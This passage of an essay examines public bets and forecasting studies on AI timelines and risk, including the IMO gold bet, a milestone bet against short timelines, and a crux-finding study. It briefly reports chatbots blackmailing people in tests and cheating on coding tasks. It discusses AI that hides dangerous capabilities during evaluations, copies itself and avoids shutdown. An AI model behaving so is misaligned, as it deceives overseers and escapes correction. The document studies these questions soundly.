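The difference turned out not to matter. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) records OpenAI's July 19 announcement that an experimental language model had written proofs in natural language over two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced its own gold two days later, and Willison noted that it had used a single model and kept to the time limit. Each company's system solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Christiano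 confirmed the result, and the Manifold market resolved to "yes".

Yudkowsky had earned his bit. But Christiano had also said in 2022 that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Neither system solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem, so the result favored Christiano's 4 percent forecast. He gets no credit against Yudkowsky for it, because Yudkowsky never gave a number.

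Christiano and Yudkowsky could have made another side bet, on whether an AI good enough for gold would solve all six problems. In 2021 Christiano gave this only a 20 percent chance and guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50. With those probabilities, five solved problems would have earned Christiano log₂(80/50), or about 0.7 bits, and offset most of his loss.

Christiano began explaining his probable defeat before the contest. In the comment with the rules, he wrote that his earliest estimates were a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own domain. Yudkowsky had also been free to pick the topic on which they disagreed most, which tends to select the other person's worst estimate. Christiano suspected that a wish to stay consistent had kept his final figure too low. But he didn't think these were the main explanation, because public progress in AI mathematics had been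 near the 90th percentile of what he expected. By that account, 8 percent may not have been a bad forecast, since a forecaster who gives gold an 8 percent chance should expect to see it only if progress is about that fast.

### An easy year

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals provided little information about new capabilities. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. The 2025 contest had only one hard problem, and it was extremely hard. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of every problem. He rated the five problems that the AI systems solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50.

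AI systems could already solve problems of about this difficulty. In May 2025 Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and in 2024 a specialised Google system had solved an Olympiad problem rated 40. The gold medals impressed Epoch AI because the models were reliable. With one submission per problem, they produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no program could check automatically. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had already distinguished results that would generate hype from results that would show something new.

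The easy year partly matched the worry Christiano had when he doubled his estimate. In 2022, a reader who had served on the jury of a similar but harder contest warned him that a program might score 35 points on the 2015 problems without being remotely able to solve problem 6. In 2025, the winning programs scored 35 without solving problem 6. However, the reader had in mind a dedicated program with special tricks for each type of problem, and Christiano too thought the main danger was a more traditional theorem prover, in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. The 2025 winners were language models, and they needed 35 points. Christiano was right about the role of luck but had underestimated language models.

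Epoch's argument doesn't take away Yudkowsky's bit, because it compares July 2025 with the months just before, while the bet depends on what the two men expected in 2021. Christiano had given the event 8 percent, so the result carried log₂(1/0.08), or 3.6 bits of surprise. If he had followed the market up to 45 percent by July 2025, earlier progress had already supplied about 2.5 of those bits, and the contest supplied only the last one or so. He should have been revising his view about 2040 throughout those years. Someone who moved from 25 to 40 percent only when the medals were announced would have updated late, and someone who had already made that move and then made it again would have counted much of the evidence twice.

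### Two camps or two men?

The bet met some conditions that other bets between pessimists and moderates do not: both men stated a probability in public, the question resolved within four years while everyone was alive, and the loser conceded. The reward was credit, which was convenient because Yudkowsky could use it straight away.

But both numbers were quick guesses and probably did not come from the two men's views about alignment. A reader who returned to the discussion after the result wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

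Other people's opinions didn't divide along the same lines either. One reader believed that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability well above 16 percent. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, though he wasn't sure. He said the reader's point made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky's position to be the more contrarian one. A researcher who saw how fast language models were improving could easily have given gold a 30 percent chance and still thought alignment would probably succeed. That researcher would have earned nearly twice as much credit against Christiano as Yudkowsky did, which would be odd if the result were evidence for pessimism.

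The result is somewhat better evidence for a narrower part of Yudkowsky's view, that the future is hard to predict and confident forecasts of slow progress are often wrong. Christiano had said in advance that losing would suggest his error bars were too narrow. In 2021, the forecaster Matthew Barnett suggested they find a question on which Yudkowsky's probability was well above 50 percent, so that Yudkowsky would risk more. Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he put at 75 percent and Christiano at 25. This is consistent with his view, but it means he can usually win credit only by giving unlikely events a somewhat higher probability than others do.

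One such event isn't enough to distinguish foresight from luck, so the two would have needed many more bets. Christiano had worked out roughly how many. With eight independent questions, each of which he put at 4 percent and Yudkowsky at 12, the odds would shift toward Christiano by a factor of (96/88)⁸, or about 2, if none of the events happened. If exactly one did, they would shift toward Yudkowsky by 3 × (88/96)⁷, or about 1.6. So even after eight bets like the Olympiad one, an onlooker who began by trusting the two men equally might have favored one over the other by odds of only 2 to 1 or less.

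## The 2022 bet against short timelines by Barnett and Besiroglu

In April 2022, two months after Christiano wrote up the Olympiad bet, the forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought dangerous AI was close. Barnett had urged Yudkowsky the previous year to risk more on his predictions. Barnett and Besiroglu both later worked at Epoch AI. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022) spread the bet over seven milestones, so it depended less on luck than a bet on a single contest.

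Barnett and Besiroglu were answering *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a LessWrong post. A week of new papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM, had alarmed its author. The author gave more than a 30 percent chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years, and wanted the effective altruism movement to start campaigning among AI experts. The day after they replied, the author withdrew the call for an alarm as rash but stood by the estimate for roughly human-level AI.

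### Seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one of the following would happen:

- An AI scores above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.
- An AI scores above 90 percent on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, without a calculator.
- An AI solves more than 80 percent of the competition-level programming problems in a set called APPS, with one attempt each and every test passed.
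- An AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, under Christiano's rules.
- A company trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at the cheapest cloud prices.
- A robot washes dishes, unloads them from an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, with an error rate below 1 percent and in less than 120 percent of the time a person takes.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent.

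Barnett said he and Besiroglu relied on benchmarks because these are fairly neutral between views of takeoff. Someone who expects no economic boom before doom can still expect AI to do well on tests first, so benchmark bets avoid the problem with Yudkowsky and Christiano's growth bets.

The two physical milestones fit this reasoning less well. One reader pointed out that an AI could become a dictator without being able to wash dishes. The retracted post's author had imagined an AI that was extremely good at software engineering but understood the physical world little better than 2022's AI did. In that scenario, the author thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely and the two mathematics milestones were plausible.

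### Thirty percent is not seventy-five

The offer was for up to $1,000, at even odds for a deadline of January 1, 2026, or at 3 to 1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favor for January 1, 2030. Someone who took the full 2030 bet would risk $3,000 to win $1,000. If p is that person's probability that at least two milestones will be met, the bet is worth taking on average when:

1,000 × p > 3,000 × (1 − p), so p > 75 percent

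The 2026 version needs only p > 50 percent.

A reader objected that the post had claimed about 30 percent, and that nobody at 30 percent has any reason to take a bet that requires 75. The 30 percent is the chance of dangerous AI within seven years, while the 75 percent is the chance of at least two milestones by 2030 that would justify taking the bet. Suppose dangerous AI within seven years would certainly bring at least two of the milestones by 2030. Someone who gave it a 30 percent chance, and gave two milestones a 50 percent chance otherwise, would put the overall chance of two milestones at 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 65 percent. They could be seriously worried and still consistently refuse the bet. To accept, they would have to put the chance of two milestones above 64 percent even if no dangerous AI was coming.

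Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fall well short of AGI, so the post's author should put the probability of reaching them well above 30 percent. They also pointed to the even-odds version of the bet. The objector agreed that the probability should be somewhat higher but didn't see why it should be 70 percent. The even-odds version was a better challenge, although its deadline fell less than a year into the post's three-to-seven-year window, which ran from April 2025 to April 2029.

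At least two of the seven milestones can be likely to happen even if each one is unlikely. If the milestones were independent, a 23 percent chance for each would give about a 50 percent chance of two or more, and 34 percent for each would give 75 percent. But general progress in AI would help with most of them, so they are correlated. At these probabilities, correlation makes it more likely that none happens, so a taker would need to think each milestone somewhat more likely to reach the same chance of two or more.

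Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he put his chance of losing below 75 percent, the point at which it would stop being worthwhile. The two sides could therefore have put the chance of two milestones being met at 60 and 80 percent, which is a small disagreement between someone who fears imminent danger and someone who doesn't. The odds explain much of the shortage of takers. So does the payout, because $1,000 on a stake of $3,000 is a return of about 3.8 percent a year for anyone who sets the stake aside until 2030. A reader later wondered whether the shortage showed that people talked about short timelines more than they believed in them. Readers also suggested paying the pessimist first, as Caplan had done.

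### A bet that settles every two years

Barnett and Besiroglu offered another way to avoid the long wait, which Besiroglu had described two weeks earlier in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022). Two people bet at agreed odds on a question that will take a long time to resolve. After a fixed period, two years in this offer, each privately gives a trusted third party their current probability, and the third party reveals both figures at once. Either person can then end the bet. The payment depends on how far the average of the two figures has moved from the original odds.

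Suppose a contract pays a pessimist $1,000 if two milestones are met by 2030, and the two sides agree on a price of $500. Two years later, the pessimist reports a 90 percent chance of this happening and the other side reports 60 percent. The average is 75 percent, so the contract is now worth $750 and the pessimist makes $250. To discourage lying, each side must accept further bets, in either direction, at roughly the odds they reported.

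One reader objected that money could change hands without anyone learning anything. If the pessimist privately put the probability at 90 percent from the start and the other side put it at 45, the average after two years would be 67.5 percent, and the pessimist would collect $175 without either side changing its mind. Besiroglu answered that whoever gets the better odds in any bet has the higher expected return. Another reader doubted that the two sides would converge on a question they couldn't yet test, and preferred to look for shorter-term questions they disagreed on.

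The procedure could in principle work for conditional risk as well as dates. A pessimist who persuaded a moderate that AGI would be deadly could collect while both were alive. But the payment would reward persuasiveness, and the moderate might be persuaded of something false.

### Conceding early

Two readers took the ordinary bets. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Helm-Burger said he mainly wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously, and that he was betting only on "frightening progress" towards an AI takeoff. A third volunteer wanted the bet cancelled if the major companies deliberately slowed down. This clause made sense for pessimists, who would otherwise lose money if they succeeded in slowing AI, but it would have been hard to enforce. When OpenAI said it had spent months testing GPT-4 before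 releasing it, a reader asked whether that counted as a slowdown, and the volunteer wasn't sure.

Barnett's confidence fell within months, after Google's Minerva model scored over 50 percent on MATH, up from a previous record of 6.9 percent. He then downloaded the problems and found that many were routine, and that the old record came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then. He now gave himself a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25 percent chance of winning the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even points for each. He said he had mainly learned how easy the test was, and that his median estimate for when AGI would arrive had moved by only a few years.

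Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, when no milestone had clearly been met. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80 percent in every subject. He expected to lose eventually and didn't want to spend years hearing people declare victory early. Besiroglu conceded that December. One of the winners accepted the money on condition that he could return it if the world turned out unexpectedly well, and promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

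In his retrospective, Barnett found something wrong with nearly every milestone. The table sets his criticisms beside what had happened by late 2026.

| Milestone | Barnett's later criticism | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years, and guessing alone scores 25% | Average well above 80%, every subject unclear |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met |
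| APPS | Incorrect programs could pass the tests | Probably met |
| Olympiad gold | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| Training run | Compute was doubling every six months, enough to pass the threshold by 2026 | 10³⁰ FLOP far off, $1 billion unclear |
| Dish robot | None, and he still suspected they were right | No public sign that it has been met |
| Tesla | 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime | No public sign that it has been met |

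Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 bet months early on the MATH and Olympiad milestones alone. The training run milestone is hard to judge because companies rarely disclose how much computing went into a single model. Both physical milestones require published failure rates, so a robot or a car could conceivably be good enough without meeting the terms. Still, about three years after the offer, a commenter noted that the benchmark and mathematics milestones had all been met, while the two "real world" ones had not. Barnett has since expressed doubt that robots will be able to replace even a tenth of US manual work by 2030.

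A commenter on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, apparently Barnett, said he lost because his timelines were too long and because he hadn't noticed that he would lose unless progress slowed down a lot. The second reason suggests that the bet partly tested how carefully each side had read the benchmarks. Christiano had similarly changed his Olympiad odds after looking at old problems.

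### What losing changed

Barnett had already shortened his timelines by the time he conceded. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, with about 2035 as the most likely time. He counted transformative AI as arriving in the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30 percent or an event of comparable significance occurs. In a later comment, he said his earlier median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had been about 2070.

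Several things had changed his mind. ChatGPT convinced him that language models could reason over many steps more easily than he had thought. He had also built a forecasting model that gave a median of 2037. He realized he had underestimated how quickly companies might raise their training budgets, and he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years rather than 20. If nothing unusual got in the way, he would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039.

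A reader thought this didn't go far enough, arguing that the bet was supposed to test the claim that AI would become dangerous between 2025 and 2029, so Barnett, having lost, should now believe the claim. Barnett disagreed, because he saw a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the world. The arithmetic supports him. If two milestones were certain by 2030 given imminent danger, and 50 percent likely otherwise, then seeing them would double the odds of imminent danger. That would raise a 30 percent probability to 46 percent, or a 5 percent probability to about 10. By 2025, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median for US growth above 5 percent was 2035 to 2040, around 20 years earlier than his colleague Ege Erdil's.

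Barnett's timelines moved closer to the pessimists', but his view of the risk did not. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* in 2024, he doubted that any single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and thought unaligned AIs would more likely integrate into society. In a comment on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plans, he put the chance of doom this century at less than 20 percent and said he believed several people there put it above 80 percent.

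In 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that builds training environments meant to help AI automate the whole economy. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argued for speeding up AI mainly because he expects it to bring medicine and prosperity to people alive today. He still considers a violent AI takeover possible but unlikely. Critics point out that he now stands to profit from this view. He answers that he had publicly argued against AI risk and pauses since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start such a company.

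### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the three founders turned from timelines to the risk itself. They argue that a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals should make predictions about today's AI as well, and they call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

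Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems, including chatbots that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or drove users to delusion. They say we would expect this behavior if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human, and that most chatbots rarely do such things. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its drives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, but nobody takes the murderous ones seriously without specific evidence.

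Barnett and colleagues also dispute the theory behind the prediction. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so they expect developers to get much closer to what they train for than evolution did. They also reject the idea that humanity gets only one try. They expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world, and they think developers can find and fix problems during that time.

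Two of their complaints are in tension. They say that the theory makes no testable predictions about current AI, but also that it would "most naturally" predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. If it does predict that, it is falsifiable and has so far done badly. They probably mean that a simple version has failed, and that its defenders have retreated to a version in which AIs behave well until they are strong enough to win. That version is hard to bet on, because it predicts the same events as the moderates' view for as long as a bet can still pay out.

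In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers the essay point by point from the pessimist side. S.K. argues that no current AI could survive without people or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying, and the absence of attempts is weak evidence about what a stronger AI would do. S.K. also thinks some existing AI behaviour is alien, such as the fixation on spirals that several chatbots have shown. In response to the hope that problems can be fixed along the way, S.K. cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its AI step by step and misses the misalignment until a late stage. The scenario shows how such a failure could happen but is no evidence that it will. S.K. adds that even a 20 percent chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build superintelligence. Many moderates put the risk at around that level, so a bet that proved them right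 might not settle what to do about it.

Other readers thought the essay asked for the wrong kind of evidence. One, commenting on a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the case for AI risk has to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, and when researchers produce it earlier, people dismiss the demonstration as artificial. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* agrees with Barnett and colleagues that testable predictions are needed. Its author is wary of high probabilities of doom, but doesn't greatly lower their estimate of the risk for that reason.

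A LessWrong commenter made a better reply with an analogy about a dog in a spreading fire. People who expect the dog to die have made many testable predictions that anyone who said the fire would go out would reject, but none that would be rejected by someone who agrees the fire will spread and thinks the dog will somehow live. Similarly, pessimists' testable predictions distinguish them from people who thought AGI was impossible in our lifetimes, but not from moderates who also expected it. If nothing before the end can test the pessimists' forecast against the moderates', that limitation applies equally to both sides.

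That seems right about the logic, but it doesn't justify confidence in either direction. Barnett has argued elsewhere that a model good enough to justify a probability of doom above 80 percent should also yield some surprising predictions about what happens before then. One of his critics answered that you can be sure a strong chess program will beat you without being able to predict its moves. Barnett replied that this assumes a contest between humanity and a single AI that wants to win, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Another commenter pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear on the way.

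In the discussion under the repost, Vasco Grilo, who had posted it, also offered a new bet of up to $10,000 against short timelines. A commenter called nonn, whose median timeline was around 2035, proposed taking $1,000 up front and repaying about twice that, with interest, in 2035. Grilo put the chance of human extinction this century far below 1 percent, but guessed there was a 25 percent chance that ordinary reasons would keep nonn from repaying him. He was still willing to pay the $1,000 up front if nonn would repay $2,000 multiplied by the growth of global stocks. Nonn stayed interested but put off the decision. Nonn had already told Grilo that short timelines were not really a crux, and that the objection to the essay was that its comparison of evolution and training was wrong.

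## A structured search for cruxes by the Forecasting Research Institute

The earlier bettors mostly bet on whatever question they disagreed about. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, looked for cruxes more systematically. It paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to spend eight weeks finding questions that would resolve by 2030 and change somebody's mind about the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the search, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

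### Eleven on each side

All eleven sceptics had taken part in an earlier tournament run by the institute, where they gave AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

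The two groups argued on a forum and in one-on-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Their estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly converged:

| | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 4–65% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
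| Sceptics | 0.10% | up to 3% | 0.12% | up to 2% |

Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4. One of those three went from 60 percent to 30 percent. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they disagreed.

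The study mostly compared moderates with sceptics. Seven of the concerned participants initially put the risk between 10 and 50 percent, and two put it below 10. The most worried participant put it at 65 percent, well below Colbourn's 90, though his figure assumes that somebody builds AGI.

The definition of catastrophe was also narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years. An AI that took control but left billions of people alive would not count. The participant who started at 65 percent came down to 55 after giving more weight to such takeovers. A reader of the institute's summary objected that extinction seemed to them perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

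The definition doesn't explain much of the gap, though. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of people within five years, the medians were 32 percent and 1 percent.

### Measuring a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, 33 to be forecast in ten minutes each and four in about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their estimate of the risk if the answer was yes. The researchers could then work out each participant's estimate of the risk if the answer was no, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the participant's current estimate.

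Suppose somebody puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent. They think a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening, and that the risk would be 6.2 percent if it did and 29.7 percent if it didn't:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

This person can't expect to end up less worried on average, because if they did, they should be less worried already. But their estimate will change by an average of about 7.5 points in one direction or the other, since it falls by 18.8 points after a yes and rises by 4.7 after a no.

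The study's first measure, the value of information, expresses this expected change on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than a move from 15 to 18 percent. In the example, learning the answer to the question provides about 0.04 bits on average. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would provide about 0.81 bits, so the question provides roughly 5 percent as much.

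That example was built to match the study's results. Each participant's most informative question was worth about 5 percent of a crystal ball for the median concerned participant and about 10 percent for the median sceptic. A question scores well only if its answer is uncertain and could change the participant's estimate substantially. Sceptics said that two escalating disasters caused by AI before 2030 would raise their estimate from about 0.1 to 1.3 percent, but they gave this only a 0.25 percent chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

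The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the gap between two people's forecasts is expected to narrow. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary pair, one of whom gives extinction a 1 percent chance and the other 40 percent. Both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which the first puts at 1 percent and the second at 44 percent, so learning whether it happened would bring them into almost complete agreement.

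The dispute about AI risk would look like this if it were really about timelines. Two such people should bet on the date of the growth, and the result would settle nearly all of their disagreement. None of the questions in the study came close to settling that much for a typical pair.

### One point out of twenty-three

One of the best questions was whether METR, the AI evaluation group, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, some version of this question narrowed the gap between the two more than any other question resolving by 2030. The study shows the calculation for a fairly typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

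| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would drive them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would bring them somewhat closer. The researchers blended the two people's odds into a single 22 percent chance of a yes and reported an expected gap of 21.48 points, which is about 1.2 points narrower than before. (Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7, a narrowing of about one point. The 1.2 seems to come from taking the percentage reduction on the logarithmic scale and applying it to the original gap.)

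Even that small narrowing depends on whose odds one uses. At Yael's 31.5 percent, the average gap afterwards is 22.7 points, the same as today. The gap shrinks in expectation only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely, which pulls the blended figure below hers. If two people give the same odds on a question, its answer can't be expected to narrow the simple gap between them. So the first of the four tests, that the two sides give different odds, matters for persuasion as well as for betting. Another pair disagreed much more about the METR question, at 1 percent and 55 percent, and by the study's calculation the answer would remove 23 percent of their disagreement.

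The METR question does well on all four tests. The groups' median odds were 25 percent and 1 percent, the deadline is 2030, the answer concerns danger and not just dates, and the winner should still be alive to collect. A yes would earn the concerned group log₂(25/1), or about 4.6 bits, and a no would earn the sceptics log₂(99/75), or 0.4. One sceptic worried that safety organisations have an incentive to announce that a model has technically met the conditions. The question is still a better crux to bet on than the Olympiad or Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, but a typical pair would probably remain about 20 points apart after it resolved, leaving most of their dispute unsettled.

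Six questions, including some on popular topics, had no value to the median person in either group. They included whether US economic growth would average 4 percent until 2030, and whether AI would write successful apps and academic review articles on its own. Many participants saw no clear link between 4 percent growth and AI risk, and didn't find such growth very surprising.

Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative one for each group was about whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about the median superforecaster. The concerned group's was about whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would ignore those researchers entirely, so that question would be expected to widen the gap between the groups. The participants probably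 assumed that people whose judgement they trusted would change their minds only if good evidence had turned up.

### The same AI, four centuries apart

The two groups, as mentioned earlier, gave almost the same odds on powerful AI by 2100. They disagreed widely about some other milestones.

| Milestone | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reliably writes bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines before 2030 | 65% | 70% |
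| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The first three rows are about cognitive work, and there the sceptics were slightly more bullish than the concerned group. The last three are about AI's effects on the world, or what it could do if it escaped human control. The division isn't perfect, since the sceptics also gave lower odds on AI beating superforecasters at forecasting. But it shows how two people can agree about AI's progress at cognitive work, and so have nothing to bet on there, while disagreeing about its power. The two groups' forecasts on that question are 405 years apart.

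The mathematics question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. If it did, the sceptics would score a full bit better than the concerned group. By their own estimates, though, the result should barely change either group's view of the risk. The concerned group's median risk was 20 percent if AI solved such a problem and about 24 percent if it didn't, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12 and 0.10 percent respectively.

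The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay between powerful AI and AI that runs the world:

- A long tail of important tasks may still need people, as happened with self-driving cars.
- Robots may lag far behind software, and an AI needs physical abilities to gather physical resources.
- Training data may run out before AI can compete with people in every field.
- People may build powerful AI and not deploy it widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20 percent chance by 2100, against 4 percent in the concerned group.

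These claims are partly about technology and partly about what people will allow. The milestone is defined by AI's power over humans, which is also much of what the dispute about risk concerns, so the 405-year gap reflects disagreement about control as well as technical progress. Three of the eleven sceptics said AI would never displace humans in this way.

The wording of that milestone is also hard to apply. It required AI's power over people to match or exceed people's power over other species in 2023. The same reader who objected to the focus on extinction asked whether it would count if people deferred to AI advisers who truly represented their interests, or if people slowly turned themselves into AIs. The reader would have preferred to ask when AI's abilities will exceed ours by as much as ours exceed those of field mice. That would be closer to a pure timeline question, but no easier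 to settle.

A survey of longer-term outcomes suggests that some of the dispute is about timing. It asked about a wider set of harms: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100.

| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
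| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the groups' forecasts for a wider set of bad AI outcomes are only ten points apart. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. This doesn't show that sceptics share the moderates' view of alignment and merely expect the trouble later, because the wider set includes very low well-being caused by people misusing AI. The concerned group gave that outcome a 2 percent chance by 2100, and the sceptics 4 percent. On AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100, the medians were 12 percent for the concerned group and 0.02 percent for the sceptics.

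### What carries over to pessimists

Pessimists and moderates mostly agree that AI will become powerful and have dangerous abilities. They might both give the METR question 60 percent, in which case they would have no reason to bet on it, even if it separates moderates from sceptics well. Disagreements within the concerned group are a better guide to possible bets, and they don't make bets on dates look promising.

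The question about 15 percent growth was the most informative one for the concerned group, but its members split six to five on whether such growth would mean higher or lower risk. Across both groups, ten people thought it would mean higher risk, eight lower, and four no change. Two of the concerned participants interpreted such growth very differently.

| | Vincent | Stella |
| --- | --- | --- |
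| Chance of growth above 15% in a year by 2070 | 35% | 52% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 30% | 10% |
| Risk if the growth happens | 60% | 1% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 14% | 20% |

Vincent thought that AI useful enough to transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI able to end the world. Stella pointed out that the question excluded production by AI outside human control, so the growth would show that people had learned to control very capable systems and could probably control later ones.

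If the growth happened, the gap between them would widen from 20 points to 59. If it didn't, Stella would become the more worried of the two. They could bet on the growth because their odds differ, but winning wouldn't bring either of them closer to persuading the other. Yudkowsky and Christiano's proposed growth bets might have had the same problem even if the two had worked out how to handle payment.

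Ume, another concerned participant, had an initial estimate of 60 percent, making them one of the closest to a pessimist in the study. Most people thought a positive finding from METR would be bad news. Ume gave such a finding a 6 percent chance and said it would lower their estimate to 3 percent. They reasoned that a misaligned AI with those abilities would be foolish to reveal them during a test, so an AI that did so would probably be aligned. Someone with this view and a typical moderate could change their estimates in opposite directions after seeing the same test result.

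Questions about alignment research look more promising, since that is what pessimists and moderates disagree about. The concerned group gave a 5 percent chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. If there were one, their median risk would fall to 2 percent. A pessimist could accept that figure but give the solution lower odds, say 1 percent. The likely outcome is that nobody finds a solution, which would favor the pessimist's forecast by only log₂(99/95), or 0.06 bits, so both sides would probably learn almost nothing from the question by 2030.

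### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

The institute had recruited the sceptics from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

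Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad. (QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.)

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

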